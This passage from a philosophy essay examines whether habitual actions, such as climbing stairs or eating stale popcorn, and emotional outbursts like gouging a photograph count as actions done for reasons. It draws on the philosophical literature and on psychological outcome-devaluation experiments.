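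### Intentions formed without deliberation

Defenders of the standard causal account, such as Randolph Clarke, answer that people can form intentions without deliberating. As Douskos presents Clarke's view, an intention to make tea governs the whole activity, including subsidiary acts such as filling the kettle. A defender can add that these subsidiary acts are indirectly intentional, because the intention to make tea activates the processes that guide them.

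Douskos objects that this would be equally true of any stretch of skilled movement, so it does not show that filling the kettle is a distinct act. He also criticises the argument that, because nobody brushes her teeth by accident, an automatic intention must produce the brushing. This argument works only if one already assumes that anything people do non-accidentally comes from an intention. He concludes that habit explains aspects of behaviour that no intention can explain.

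These objections damage Clarke's account more than the instrumentalist account, which does not require a separate intention for every step. If someone's wish for tea starts the whole routine, and she believes the routine will produce tea, she may meet that account's conditions even if we cannot say exactly how the routine divides into acts.

Felletti proposes that habitual actions are exercises of agency but less than fully intentional, and that the causal theory remains the right theory of intentional action. This compromise avoids counterexamples by narrowing what the theory covers. But the theory would then no longer explain the woman's statement that she climbs for the exercise.

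In *An Anscombean Perspective on Habitual Action*, Kalis and Ometto (2019) criticise causalists such as Peter Railton and Nomy Arpaly, who think that the reasons behind habitual acts can be unconscious mental states or processes. First, they say it is unclear what entitles causalists to assume that such states are present in just those cases where we want to say that the agent acted for a reason. Second, they argue that to rule out cases like Davidson's climber, where the reason does not cause the action in the right way, causalists require the reason to work through practical reasoning or the agent to treat it as her reason. But Railton says that neither happens in habitual action.

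The second complaint is weaker than it looks, because a causalist can require guidance instead, as in the repair that Speaks sketches. Someone who fills the kettle while planning her day still turns off the tap before the water overflows. Her wish for tea can guide her movements without her attending to it. The first complaint is harder to answer, since the causalist needs some evidence that the wish is guiding her movements.

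### Answering the question "Why?"

Following Anscombe, Kalis and Ometto prefer to say that an agent acts intentionally when she knows what she is doing, and typically why, without having to observe herself. Someone who leans against a doorbell and is surprised to learn that she is ringing it cannot say what she is ringing it for. A cook making risotto knows the whole time why she is chopping onions, even if she never thinks about it, so she can chop them intentionally without having deliberated beforehand.

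Kalis and Ometto's main example is a runner who always reaches for her shoes at nine in the morning, and does so the day after seriously injuring her knee. If someone asks why she is putting them on, she can answer that she wants to go running. They argue that this is enough for her to be doing it for a reason, even if she had decided the day before to stop running. They accept that some habitual behaviour fails this test. In a story that psychologists often repeat, Soviet soldiers on a secret mission to Cuba landed and unthinkingly marched away in perfect formation. Kalis and Ometto think that whether the soldiers marched for a reason depends on whether they could have said why.

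Michael Brownstein has argued that people who act from skill or habit often invent their answers when asked to explain what they did. He cites players who catch accelerating balls and report that the balls were falling at a constant speed. Kalis and Ometto reply that the players are mistaken about the ball but still know they are running to a certain spot to catch it.

This reply works well for the ball player but less well for the woman on the stairs. Kalis and Ometto hold that agents cannot be mistaken about how means and ends relate in their own actions, because what someone does intentionally depends on what she takes herself to be doing. On this account, as on Ginet's, the woman seems to be climbing for the exercise even if only fear moves her, provided she sincerely takes herself to be getting exercise. Kalis and Ometto make a good case that people can act for a reason without deliberating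 first, but they have more difficulty distinguishing a habitual act done for the reason the agent gives from one that merely fits it.

### Habits that need no further reason

Owens holds that a habitual act can make sense without a reason. Chris arrives at a beach in his swimming trunks and finds that most people there are naked. As far as he knows, he has no reason to keep his trunks on, and he is not even embarrassed about his body. He thinks "I don't go naked in public" and keeps them on. Owens regards this as a plainly intentional action that Chris's habit makes intelligible. He contrasts Chris with a man who craves sawdust and eats it without seeing any point in it. A vitamin deficiency might explain why the man eats it, but it would not make sense of his eating as something he does intentionally.

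Unlike the man with the sawdust, Chris acquired his habit by repeatedly choosing to wear trunks, and he would not let it determine what he wears if he thought the habit worthless. But he need not see any value in wearing trunks *today*. Owens thinks policies are different. If someone runs every morning to live longer, and then learns that running is more likely to cause a seizure, her policy no longer makes sense of her running. A habit of walking that began with a different reason each day can still make sense of Friday's walk, even if none of those reasons applies on Friday.

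Owens rejects the objection that Chris does have a reason, namely to keep up his custom. He argues that the thought about going naked stops Chris from deliberating, so it does not count in favour of the trunks in his deliberation. Such pure cases may be rare (Owens says that habit rarely operates alone), but they would make the woman's position harder to assess. If a habit alone can make sense of an action, then the fact that her climb makes sense is no evidence that she climbed for exercise.

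Hornett thinks instead that habit supplies a reason of its own. Bert cannot decide between two cafés and ends up at the diner where he always eats. He knows what to expect there, so the diner's familiarity is a genuine reason to go, though not a strong one. Hornett holds that the force of habit is a feeling of familiarity that reveals this reason and inclines the agent to act on it. The feeling can move people without deliberation, as pain does, which would explain why they so often act on habit automatically. He answers the objection that habit dulls experience by saying that the feeling is not a separate sensation like a tickle, and that fading into the background is part of what makes something feel familiar.

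If Hornett is right, the woman has two reasons for climbing, the exercise and the familiarity of the stairs, and she can act for both. But it is hard to believe that every habit works this way. Someone who bites his nails does not seem to do it *for the reason* that it is familiar, and the feeling of familiarity is so far in the background that it gives him little evidence that he does.

### The kettle, the wrong turning and the kind act

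Someone comes downstairs in the morning and puts the kettle on while thinking about a meeting. When asked why, she says she is making tea. Pollard's thesis suggests that her action may well be rational even though she does not do it for a reason. Clarke would trace it to her intention to make tea, and Kalis and Ometto would point to the answer she gives. It is not clear what we gain by denying that she does it for the tea. She wants tea, she knows how to make it, and she would not put the kettle on if there were already a full pot on the table. She has not thought about any of this beforehand, but the instrumentalist account does not require her to.

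The blog post *Are routine actions rational?* raises a more serious doubt about the account's causal condition. Brett has gone to his fridge for beer several times a day for years. One evening he notices that he has taken the last bottle. The next morning he wants a beer and opens the fridge anyway, although if asked he would have said there was none left. His desire triggered the routine, and his belief that the beer was gone failed to stop it. The post argues that even on ordinary days, his belief that there is beer in the fridge plays no causal role. Only half of his reason, the desire, then causes the action. The post still favours calling the routine rational because it is well suited to getting him what he wants. In a comment, Pierre Jacob asks whether a reflex that is well adapted to its surroundings would be rational too.

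Brett's mistake shows that a belief can fail to interrupt a routine on a particular morning, but his beliefs may still help to keep the routine going. If he moved his beer to the cellar, he would presumably stop going to the fridge after a few mistakes, perhaps partly because he no longer believed there was beer in it. If so, his earlier belief was a standing cause of the routine, although it did nothing noticeable on any given day. A sceptic could reply that the disappointments retrained him and his beliefs played no part, and the example doesn't show which explanation is right.

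Habit and intention conflict when a woman sets out on a Saturday to visit her sister but turns towards her office at a junction, as she does every weekday. Philosophers and psychologists call this wrong turning a slip. She wants to see her sister, but she does not believe that the road to the office leads there, so the turn fails the second condition of the instrumentalist account. Without an exclusion clause, the account therefore correctly implies that she did not turn that way in order to see her sister. Hornett explains such cases as errors about what is familiar. Someone who takes out his own keys at a friend's door is responding to a mistaken feeling that this is the usual thing to do there.

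Santiago Amaya argues that slips are intentional actions that go against the agent's beliefs, and that habits can therefore guide intentional action just as beliefs do. If he is right, some intentional actions do not fit the instrumentalist account, but that account is only meant to cover actions done for a reason. Amaya also thinks that habits can help to make actions rational. A habit that takes the driver to work five days a week is useful, but its usefulness does not give her a reason to turn towards the office on a Saturday.

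On Mondays she makes the same turn with as little thought, and it takes her where she wants to go. The slip raises the possibility that habit alone causes the turn on Mondays too, and that it just happens to be the turn she has reason to make.

In the third case, a man sees his neighbour struggling with her shopping and takes one of the bags before thinking about it, as he has done for years. *Can Virtuous Actions be Both Habitual and Rational?* (2003) says that virtuous actions seem to be both habitual and rational, but that the intuitive idea of habit is hard to reconcile with the prevailing philosophical account of rational action. This matters because, as Audi (2009) points out in *Moral virtue and reasons for action*, people deserve little or no credit for doing the right thing unless they do it for the right kind of reason. A further reason to reject the strict exclusion clause is that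 it would let a man who has to talk himself into helping earn credit for it, but not a man whose kindness had become second nature.

Owens suggests that virtues differ in how they explain actions. Helping someone is desirable whatever the helper has done in the past, so the neighbour's need is enough to make sense of taking the bag. Truthfulness can be different. In another of his examples, an author asks Sarah what she thought of a chapter she disliked. The truth will hurt him and do nobody any good, but she tactfully tells it because she is not a liar. Owens thinks her habit makes sense of this, since truthfulness may be worth having for its own sake even when a particular truth is not worth telling. If so, a kind act done from habit will typically also have a reason, while a truthful one may be explained only by the virtue.

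### Whether the agent would stop if the reason lapsed

One way to tell whether a habitual act is done for a reason is to ask whether the agent would stop or adjust if the reason no longer applied. The tea drinker would leave the kettle alone if she saw a full pot. The kind man would let go of the bag if his neighbour said she was carrying it to strengthen her arms. The woman on the stairs would take the lift if a doctor told her climbing was ruining her knees. According to this proposal, all three act for reasons, although none of them deliberates.

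An obvious objection is that this shows only that they are in control. Owens says that he might stop biting his nails if he became convinced that the sight disgusted someone, but that this would not show he had been biting them intentionally, let alone for a reason. He also distinguishes complying with a reason, which requires being moved by it, from merely conforming to it. Someone who habitually follows a wise parent's advice may do what there is good reason to do, and not by accident, without having any idea what the reasons are. Similarly, the woman's concern for her health might lead her to stop climbing if it damaged her knees, even if she climbs only out of fear.

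A defender of the proposal can answer by changing the example. The doctor's warning both removed a reason for climbing and added a reason against it. Suppose the woman learns instead that four flights a day make no difference to her fitness but do her no harm. If she climbs only out of fear, she will carry on, but if she climbs for the exercise, she no longer has a reason to climb and we can expect her to stop, though perhaps not right away. We can also look at whether she adjusts the climb to get enough exercise, for instance by going up two extra floors on days when she has missed her swim, since a mere readiness to stop would not lead her to do that.

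The revised test can still give the wrong result when the woman has two motives, because fear may keep her climbing after she loses a wish for exercise that she had been acting on. The injured runner still reaches for her shoes when running has become a bad idea, but that hardly shows that she had no reason for reaching for them the week before.

The reverse error seems possible too. Suppose habit alone takes the woman up the stairs, but every few months she considers whether the climb is still good exercise, and she would give it up if she decided it wasn't. She passes the test. If her wish for exercise maintains the habit and the habit produces the climb, then the habit is an implementing cause, and her reason takes effect through it, much as her decisions take effect through her nerves. She can therefore be climbing for the exercise even on a morning when she doesn't think about exercise,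 though a critic could say that her wish explains only why she has kept the habit, and that the habit alone explains today's climb.

A reason that merely started the habit is different. If she started taking the stairs for exercise ten years ago and has not cared about her fitness since, exercise explains how she got the habit, but she would be wrong to give it as her reason for taking them today. To tell these cases apart, we have to know how, and how soon, the habit changes once the reason is gone. Kalis and Ometto report that psychologists usually define habits as insensitive to *short-term* changes in a person's goals. A habit could fit that definition and still depend on a reason over several months, so a one-morning test could easily miss the dependence.

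## What experiments show about habits and goals

Psychologists have a standard test of whether an action depends on its outcome, called outcome devaluation, which *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) explains. It resembles telling the woman who climbs the stairs that four flights a day make no difference to her fitness, then watching whether she still climbs. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then make the pellets worthless to it, either by letting it eat its fill of them or by pairing them with a drug that causes nausea. Finally they return the rat to the lever and count its presses. The lever delivers nothing at this stage, because a rat that earned a pellet and found it disgusting could learn on the spot to stop. The rat therefore has to rely on what it already knows: that pressing produces pellets and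 that it no longer wants them.

If the rat presses less, its pressing seems to have depended on the pellets. If it presses just as much, something else, such as the sight of the lever, seems to be enough to trigger the pressing. Similarly, if a person adjusts their behavior, this suggests that the goal was guiding it, while persisting suggests that it was not.

Neither inference is certain. If the woman keeps climbing after she loses her wish for exercise, she may still have been acting on that wish before, since habit, like fear, can keep her going without it. If she stops, she may have been climbing only from habit until the news made her think about it.

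### Rats that no longer want the food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, gave hungry rats two kinds of food. The rats earned one by pressing a lever and got the other whatever they did. Adams and Dickinson then conditioned an aversion to the earned food in one group and to the free food in the other. In a test without any food, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the other group. The result held whether the two foods had come on separate days or in alternation within a session, and a later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The difference depended on which food the lever had produced, and a general loss of appetite can't explain it, because both groups had acquired an aversion to one food.

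Longer training can remove this sensitivity. According to de Wit and colleagues, extensively trained rats keep pressing for food they no longer want. Dickinson argued that this happens because an overtrained rat no longer experiences any connection between changes in how it presses and changes in what it gets, not because of the amount of training itself. Rats with little training also became insensitive if their rewards had depended only loosely on how fast they pressed. If people are similar, a very regular habit is especially likely to become detached from its purpose. The woman climbs every working morning, so she has no recent experience of what happens to her fitness when she doesn't.

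### Stale popcorn

Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011), in *The Pull of the Past*, ran the test in a campus cinema. In a pilot study they asked 22 people why they ate popcorn at the cinema, and 17 said that it tasted good, or something close to that. They therefore varied the taste by using popcorn that was either an hour or seven days old. They gave 98 cinema-goers a box to eat during 15 minutes of trailers. Another 60 people got the same popcorn in a meeting room, where they watched music videos. The measure of habit was how often participants said they ate popcorn at the cinema.

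In a second experiment, 89 people sat in the cinema with a box of popcorn whose handle kept one hand occupied, so that some of them had to eat with the hand they did not normally use. The table shows the estimated percentage-point drop, in both experiments, in how much of the box people ate when the popcorn was stale. A negative number means they ate more when it was stale.

| Popcorn habit | Cinema (first experiment) | Meeting room (first experiment) | Cinema, usual hand (second experiment) | Cinema, other hand (second experiment) |
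|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30 | 11 | 12 | 0 |
| Moderate | 20 | 17 | 1 | 6 |
| Strong | 10 | 23 | −9 | 13 |

People with strong habits disliked the stale popcorn as much as everyone else. Yet in the first experiment they ate about 63 per cent of the box in the cinema, with no significant difference between fresh and stale. In the meeting room they ate about half as much stale popcorn as fresh. Neal and colleagues conclude that the cinema triggers the habit, and that a new setting or using the non-dominant hand lets people act on their preferences.

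The results are less clear than this conclusion suggests. The 10-point difference for strong habits in the cinema has a standard error of nearly 7 points, so the data are consistent with no difference and with a reduction of more than 20 points. The 13-point drop when people ate with the other hand narrowly missed statistical significance. People with weak habits unexpectedly ate as much stale popcorn as fresh with that hand, perhaps because they ate so little of either. The experimenters also recruited the meeting-room group separately, through flyers, so the two groups in the first experiment may have differed in more than their surroundings.

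Neal and colleagues left out 31 people who refused the popcorn or ate none of it, so their results concern how much people eat from a free box once they have started. The results don't explain why people buy popcorn, but they give some reason to doubt a habitual eater who says, halfway through the trailers, that she is eating it for the taste.

### Attempts to train habits in people

People in the popcorn study already had their habits, but producing an inflexible habit in the laboratory has proved harder. When de Wit and colleagues published their paper, only one experiment had shown that longer training makes people less sensitive to devaluation. They describe five failed attempts of their own, made between 2011 and 2016.

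In one experiment, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal in response to signals to avoid an unpleasant electric shock to the left or right wrist. One group practised twice with each signal and another 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that it would receive no more shocks. Responses to the signal for that wrist fell by 74 per cent on average, compared with 2 per cent for the wrist that could still be shocked. The extra practice made no significant difference to this pattern.

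In a version with loud noises, 72 people completed up to 96 practice trials per signal over two days. They cut their responses to the harmless signal by 79 per cent, and the most practised group was no less flexible than the least practised. Another experiment compared 160 repetitions with 32. The last two were attempts to replicate the earlier positive result. Longer training did not strengthen habits in any of these experiments.

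The participants pressed a pedal for only two days, far less practice than years of climbing a staircase every morning, so these failures do not show that people lack inflexible habits. The participants were also told explicitly that one response had become pointless, a prompt to think about it that the woman in the lobby does not get. Still, the failures are evidence against the idea that repetition alone quickly makes an action independent of its goal.

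The difficulty does not seem limited to devaluation. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, used a test in which the reward keeps its value but responding now prevents it, and this test did not reveal trained habits either. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that researchers can also mistake a purposeful action for a habit. If experimenters reduce the value of an outcome too little, people may carry on because they still want it. This is a fair worry about the popcorn, whose average rating fell only from 3.6 to 2.7 on a seven-point scale, but the drop was large enough to make people with weak habits eat much less in the same cinema.

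### When people have to respond fast

Some habits appear only when people have very little time to respond. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* summarises an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues (2019) in which participants learned which of four keys to press for each of four symbols. One group practised for 4,000 trials over four days, the other for about 40 trials. Both groups then learned a new rule that swapped the correct keys for two of the symbols. The group with four days of practice pressed the old key more often than the other group, but only when participants had less than 600 milliseconds to respond. Hardwick and colleagues suggest that the habit is active all along, but that people usually have time for a slower, goal-directed response to override it.

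Here a habit clearly bypasses the reason. The participants wanted to press the correct key and had learned which one it was, but they pressed the old one. However, most everyday actions allow more than six tenths of a second. The woman has several seconds to cross the lobby, which is long enough to reconsider, although she may not.

Time pressure may not expose every kind of habit. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (2026) compared the swapped-keys task with a devaluation task. In the swapped-keys task, people made more habitual responses when they had only 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to respond, and fewer as the time increased. In the devaluation task, habitual responses became more common with more time. One possible explanation is that a new rule takes longer to recall than an old one. If so, fast slips in the swapped-keys task may reflect slow recall more than indifference to the goal.

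Distraction has a clearer effect in devaluation tasks. In *Taxing working memory shifts the balance from goals to stimulus-response habits*, van Timmeren, Watson and colleagues had half of their participants hold information in mind during the test. These participants more often failed to withhold a trained response whose outcome had lost its value. The evidence on stress is mixed. *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* (Wood, Mazar and Neal, 2021) cites experiments in which stressed people stuck to habitual choices, but a 2025 experiment, *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control*, did not find this after acute stress.

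### Whether habits have goals of their own

Wood and colleagues hold that habits and goals belong to separate but interacting systems. After a person has repeatedly done a rewarded action in a stable setting, the setting brings the action to mind without any goal. She can still override the habit if she has enough motivation and opportunity. On this view, a habit can be "goal aligned" without depending on the goal. Fastening a seatbelt keeps a driver safe, but she doesn't have to be pursuing safety, even unconsciously, each time she does it.

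Part of the evidence comes from brain damage. Parkinson's disease can impair people's ability to learn a task by habit while leaving them able to learn it in a flexible, goal-driven way, and amnesia can do the reverse. Other evidence comes from a study of frequent runners, who recognised the word "running" faster after a subliminal glimpse of words for the places where they ran. A glimpse of words for their own running goals had this effect only on occasional runners, who presumably still had to motivate themselves.

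Kruglanski and Szumowska (2020), in *Habitual Behavior Is Goal-Driven*, see no need to believe in purposeless behaviour. They argue that habitual behaviour responds when a goal loses its value or becomes harder to attain, though perhaps slowly, because people pay little attention to the consequences of a routine. If a habit continues after its original goal is gone, they suggest, it has probably become attached to a different one. They give the example of a professor who heads for his usual door although he knows it is closed for renovation. Wood and colleagues take their view to be that a leftover goal of using the old entrance has overridden his goal of using the new one.

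Wood and colleagues object that no experiment could refute this theory, since its defenders can always propose another goal when one is ruled out. That is a good objection to the claim that every action has some goal, but a poor one to a specific proposal, such as the psychologist Jan De Houwer's suggestion that habitual popcorn eaters value popcorn as part of going to the cinema. Wood and colleagues answer that such people would have reported liking the stale popcorn more. But someone can enjoy the ritual and dislike the taste. In the second popcorn experiment, people with stronger habits even tended to prefer more abstract descriptions of what they were doing, such as "part of the movie experience".

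The experiment in which participants ate with their non-dominant hand is better evidence against De Houwer's suggestion. They were still at the cinema, so the ritual should have mattered just as much to them, yet those with strong habits ate less stale popcorn than fresh. However, this is also one of the borderline results.

The two sides have also disagreed about the same data. De Houwer and his collaborators trained people to press keys for points and then told them that the points had changed, and the participants switched easily. Wood and colleagues reanalysed the response times and found that, just after the change, people responded more slowly on the items designed to build habits than on the other items, as if they had to suppress a habit. De Houwer, Buabang and colleagues (2023) reply in *Reasons to Remain Critical About the Literature on Habits* that this reanalysis is misleading,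 and that a finer-grained one supports the goal-directed account. In *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research*, De Houwer (2019) traces many such difficulties to definitions. If a habit is defined as an action that no goal mediates, researchers cannot classify an action as a habit until they know what causes it.

This dispute matters less for reason explanations than one might expect. If the person eating stale popcorn says that she eats it for the taste, she is wrong on either theory. Kruglanski and Szumowska's theory implies that she has a different operative reason, perhaps that popcorn belongs to an evening out, while Wood and colleagues' theory implies that she may have none. An experiment can show that taste made no difference without deciding between the two theories.

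### Why common habits do not make most reason explanations false

Neal, Wood and Quinn (2006), in *Habits*, report that much of everyday action is habitual repetition, citing diary studies in which people record what they are doing during the day. These diaries do not show that habitual actions bypass the agent's reasons, so they do not show that reasons seldom explain what people do. Diary research of this kind can count an action as a strong habit because someone does it often in a stable setting. Taking a pill with breakfast every day would count, even if the man who takes it would stop on the day his doctor told him to.

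The experiments support a narrower claim, that a habit can bypass a reason when the agent is in the usual setting and acts in the usual way, or has too little time or attention to do otherwise. Wood and colleagues describe a study of students who moved to a new university, which suggests that the setting also matters outside the laboratory. Students who could exercise in the same kind of place as before kept up their habit whatever they intended, while those whose surroundings changed kept exercising only if they strongly intended to.

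Even in these conditions, a habit bypasses only particular reasons. Someone who keeps eating popcorn regardless of its taste would presumably stop if she learned that it was poisonous. The laboratory tests also cover a short period, often minutes after the outcome has lost its value, so they do not show that a habit would survive for months without the reason that maintained it.

Habits and reasons often favour the same action, too. Wood and colleagues describe a two-week study that measured people's exercise habits, daily intentions and actual movement. On days when people had weak intentions to exercise, those with stronger habits were more active. On days when their intentions were strong, habit strength did not predict activity. The same person could therefore exercise mainly from habit on Monday and mainly because she meant to on Tuesday. Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent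 interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, gave 60 people a task in which their goals sometimes matched a trained sequence of actions and sometimes conflicted with it. The response shows whether habit or goal prevailed when the two conflict, but the response alone cannot show what produced it when they match, as they do on the woman's staircase.

Finally, even if most actions were habits that bypassed reasons, most of the reason explanations people actually give could still be true. People rarely ask why someone fastened her seatbelt and more often ask why she changed jobs or sold her car, which she has not done hundreds of times in the same setting. This point applies less to the woman on the stairs, because her colleague has asked about something she does every day, in the same place and in the same way.

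## Actions done out of emotion with no further purpose

The woman who climbs the stairs out of habit can at least say what the climb is good for, but some actions done in anger, grief or joy do not seem to be good for anything. Jane, who hates Joan, comes across a photograph of her and gouges out the eyes. She does it on purpose, but apparently not to achieve anything. Rosalind Hursthouse discussed such cases in her 1991 paper "Arational Actions", and philosophers still disagree about whether people like Jane act for a reason.

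### Hursthouse's argument

Scarantino and Nielsen (2015), in *Voodoo dolls and angry lions*, list six of Hursthouse's examples. People rumple someone's hair out of love, gouge holes in a picture out of hatred, kick a door in anger, jump up and down for joy, roll around in a dead wife's clothes out of grief, and cover their faces in the dark out of shame. Hursthouse calls an action arational if it meets three conditions:

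1. the agent does it intentionally;
2. she does not do it for a reason;
3. she would not have done it if she had not been in the grip of an emotion.

A reason here is a desire together with a suitable belief, as in Davidson's theory. Hursthouse allows that Jane wants to gouge the photograph, but Jane has no belief that would give the gouging a point. If we say that Jane wants to hurt Joan, we also have to say that Jane has a belief connecting hurting Joan with damaging a piece of paper. Bloom (2010), in *Explaining Emotional Outbursts*, quotes Hursthouse as saying that this belief would have to be "something absurd", such as that the photograph is Joan.

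Hursthouse also considers two less absurd suggestions. Perhaps Jane wants to express her hatred and believes that this will do so, or she wants pleasure and believes that this will give her some. Either could be true of somebody, but people often do such things without separately wanting to express themselves or expecting to enjoy it. Hursthouse instead says that Jane hated Joan and just wanted to do it, and that being in the grip of hatred explains the action as much as anything else does.

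Hursthouse does not claim that everything on her list is always arational. A mother who rumples her child's hair because she believes it will show her love does it for an ordinary reason. Hursthouse also accepts the usual explanation of much emotional behaviour, such as running from a bull. The runner is afraid, but he also wants to stay alive and believes running will help.

One could resist her argument by denying that arational actions are intentional. Bloom argues that someone who has identified her emotion can act in order to express it, while someone who has not is reacting much as she would in a reflex. Neither claim is convincing. Jane can know that she hates Joan and still have no wish to express it, and someone acting by reflex would hardly be able to pick out the eyes in a picture. In *How and Why to Express the Emotions*, Bennett (2021) makes a similar point about a man who kicks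 his broken-down car in anger, but who aims the kick and carries it out accurately.

### The desire to do just that

Michael Smith thinks Hursthouse overlooked the simplest belief and desire. Jane wants to gouge out the eyes in the photograph, and she believes that what she is doing is a way to do it. This belief isn't absurd, and the explanation doesn't require her to have a further purpose.

Jane probably does have such a belief. If she started with a butter knife and it left no mark, she would look for something sharper. But the explanation tells us very little, because the puzzle is why anyone would *want* to gouge a photograph. Smith calls it "distinctly unsatisfying" and adds that Jane is in the grip of hatred, which disposes people to want such things. He still treats the belief and desire as central. On his view, they make Jane's movements an action rather than something that happens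 to her, and her hatred explains why she has the desire.

Kovach and De Lancey object that this makes the belief and desire superfluous. If hatred by definition disposes people to do this kind of thing, we can explain what Jane did by her hatred alone. They are right that her hatred explains why she attacked the photograph instead of leaving it in the drawer, which is what most people would ask. But her belief about what would mark the paper explains why she put down the butter knife and fetched the scissors, which her hatred does not.

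Another complaint is that Smith's reply is too easy, because a defender can answer any counterexample by saying that the agent wanted to do exactly that. Yip tries to answer this complaint in *Emotions as Modulators of Desire* by explaining how emotions lead to such specific desires. On Yip's theory, emotions motivate people mainly by changing which desires they have at the time and how strong those desires are. Fear strengthens the desire to move away from the thing feared, and may weaken the desire to look brave in front of a friend. Some connections between emotions and desires are probably inborn. People acquire others by repeatedly making the same choice in the same kind of situation, so a frightened person may immediately want to reach for her phone.

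Jane's desire could have such a history. As she grew up, she may have learned that attacking people is unacceptable and turned to symbolic substitutes, until anger began to make her want to attack pictures. She would not have to reason about any of this today. Yip thinks this answers the charge that Smith's reply is ad hoc, because a claim about how Jane acquired the desire has to fit the facts of her life.

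That is an improvement, but the agent may not have such a history. Someone might gouge a photograph for the first time in her life. Yip allows that one traumatic experience can create a lasting connection between a kind of situation and a desire, but she may not have had such an experience. We would then still want to know what made the photograph such an obvious target.

### Why a photograph, and why the eyes

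Peter Goldie starts from Jane's desire to scratch out Joan's actual eyes, which he thinks her hatred makes intelligible without further explanation. Ethical scruples or fear of the law keep her from doing so. She is left with a wish, which for Goldie means that she desires to do it and also imagines doing it, or is disposed to imagine it. Because the photograph represents Joan, Jane can scratch out the eyes in the picture instead.

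Unlike Smith's reply, Goldie's account explains why Jane chose a picture of Joan and why she went for the eyes. But it doesn't explain why her wish led her to act. Kovach and De Lancey point out that people imagine many things without acting them out. Jane could have pictured the attack and put the photograph away. To explain why she didn't, Goldie seems to need to say that she had a desire to damage the photograph itself, which is what Smith proposed. The account doesn't explain the kicked door either, because the door need not represent anyone. Goldie concedes that someone who kicks it may just be venting his anger on the nearest thing, and that Hursthouse's explanation is then closer to the truth.

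Sabine Döring doubts that Jane's attack on the photograph of Joan is a substitute for a more literal one. In a passage that Bennett quotes, she argues that scratching out a rival's eyes is already a symbol of hatred and part of a culture's idea of how women behave. If so, Jane would have been acting symbolically even if she had attacked Joan herself. Döring adds that people can choose more or less appropriate symbols for what they feel, and that expressive actions can be rational to this extent.

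Bennett (2016), in *Expressive Actions*, develops this thought by arguing that many of Hursthouse's examples are actions done for a reason. He describes how he and his brothers chose to carry their grandfather's coffin at his funeral rather than leave it to the staff. Bennett considers several possible purposes, such as following custom, pleasing their mother or communicating something to the other mourners. He thinks these leave out an important reason, which is that carrying the coffin was a fitting way to honour their grandfather. It was almost the last thing anyone could do for him, it brought them close to his body, and it required strength and self-control when both were hard to find. The act did justice to their loss, and they did not need it to achieve anything more.

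Bennett concludes that such an act seems to lack a reason only if we assume that every reason concerns a means to a further end. The instrumentalist account can explain why the brothers carried the coffin fairly easily, provided that honouring someone can be an end in itself. They wanted to honour their grandfather and believed that carrying his coffin was a way to do so.

The photograph case is harder. Bennett observes that the eyes are not an arbitrary target, since Joan would not be beautiful without them, and a jealous person might want to bring her rival down to her own miserable level. He thinks it is enough that the gouging captures how Jane feels, and that she need not have any suppressed desire to do this to Joan herself. He expects the objection that Jane, unlike the brothers, did not deliberate, and he answers that people often respond to reasons spontaneously.

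That answer is correct as far as it goes, as the tea drinker and her kettle showed. But Bennett's interpretation establishes only that gouging the eyes would suit someone looking for a way to express jealousy, not that its suitability moved Jane. There is some evidence that suitability moved the brothers, since they thought the matter over and Bennett says they might have regretted deciding otherwise. Jane may have given it no thought, and perhaps she would have been just as content to smash Joan's coffee mug. In that case, the claim that she was doing justice to her feelings looks like a rationalization, a reason constructed afterwards for an action it did not produce.

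Bennett thinks his account of emotional behaviour fits grief, pride, shame and affection, which mark what matters to a person, but not fear, which mainly protects people from danger. The account is also difficult to apply to a man who kicks a door after an upsetting call from his boss but would have kicked the bin if it had been nearer.

### Whether an emotion can move someone on its own

The replies so far are attempts to find a reason for what Jane does. Döring instead agrees with Hursthouse that an emotion can motivate an action without a belief and desire, and tries to explain how. According to Döring, an emotion represents its object in a certain light. Hatred represents a rival as awful, and grief represents a death as a loss. An emotion also includes a feeling, or affect, which moves the person to act. In fear, the way the emotion represents its object also gives the person an end,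 since there is something to be done about danger. Grief gives the person no end, because nothing can undo the death, but the feeling still moves them to act, and the result is an arational action. Jane's hatred may be similar, if there is nothing she can do to make Joan seem less awful.

Scarantino and Nielsen think Döring misdescribes hatred, because its end is to hurt the hated person. They also object that many feelings do not move people to act. Someone can feel the air from a ceiling fan in her hair without being inclined to do anything. Unless Döring can say what makes emotional feelings different, "she did it from a feeling of hatred" explains little more than "she did it out of hatred".

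Scarantino and Nielsen nevertheless agree with Döring and Hursthouse that emotions can explain actions without the help of beliefs and desires. They give two examples. In the first, John rolls around in his dead wife's clothes out of grief. Another John might do this regularly because he has a fetish for the clothes, without feeling grief or any other emotion. Both men want to roll around in the clothes and believe they are doing so. So the belief and desire are not sufficient for an action done out of grief. In the second, which they take from DeLancey, a father shoots a vicious dog that attacked his daughter and keeps shooting long after it is dead. If he were acting on a desire to kill the dog and a belief that shooting would kill it, he should have stopped. They infer that something else was moving him.

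The example of the two Johns shows that a belief and desire do not fully explain an emotional action, but it doesn't rule them out as causes. If only the grieving John trembles, Yip can say that grief causes both the trembling and the desire. Yip suggests that emotional actions can be urgent because people stop deliberating sooner when one desire is very strong. Scarantino and Nielsen had already objected to earlier appeals to the strength of desires, arguing that we have no reason to assume a desire caused by grief is always stronger than one caused by a fetish. This is a fair point, but Yip needs the desire to be strong only when the action is urgent.

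The dog is a better example for their side. Yip discusses a similar argument by Wiegman, who holds that a desire should stop producing behaviour once the agent registers that she has satisfied it. Yip answers that people can want to be *engaged* in an activity, with no end point. Jane might want to be destroying things that remind her of Joan, and so look for more after she finishes with the photograph. The father might want to be shooting the dog, whether or not it is dead. This is possible, but it invites the complaint Wood and colleagues made about the goals behind habits, that a defender who can reword the desire to fit whatever the father does protects the theory by making it harder to test.

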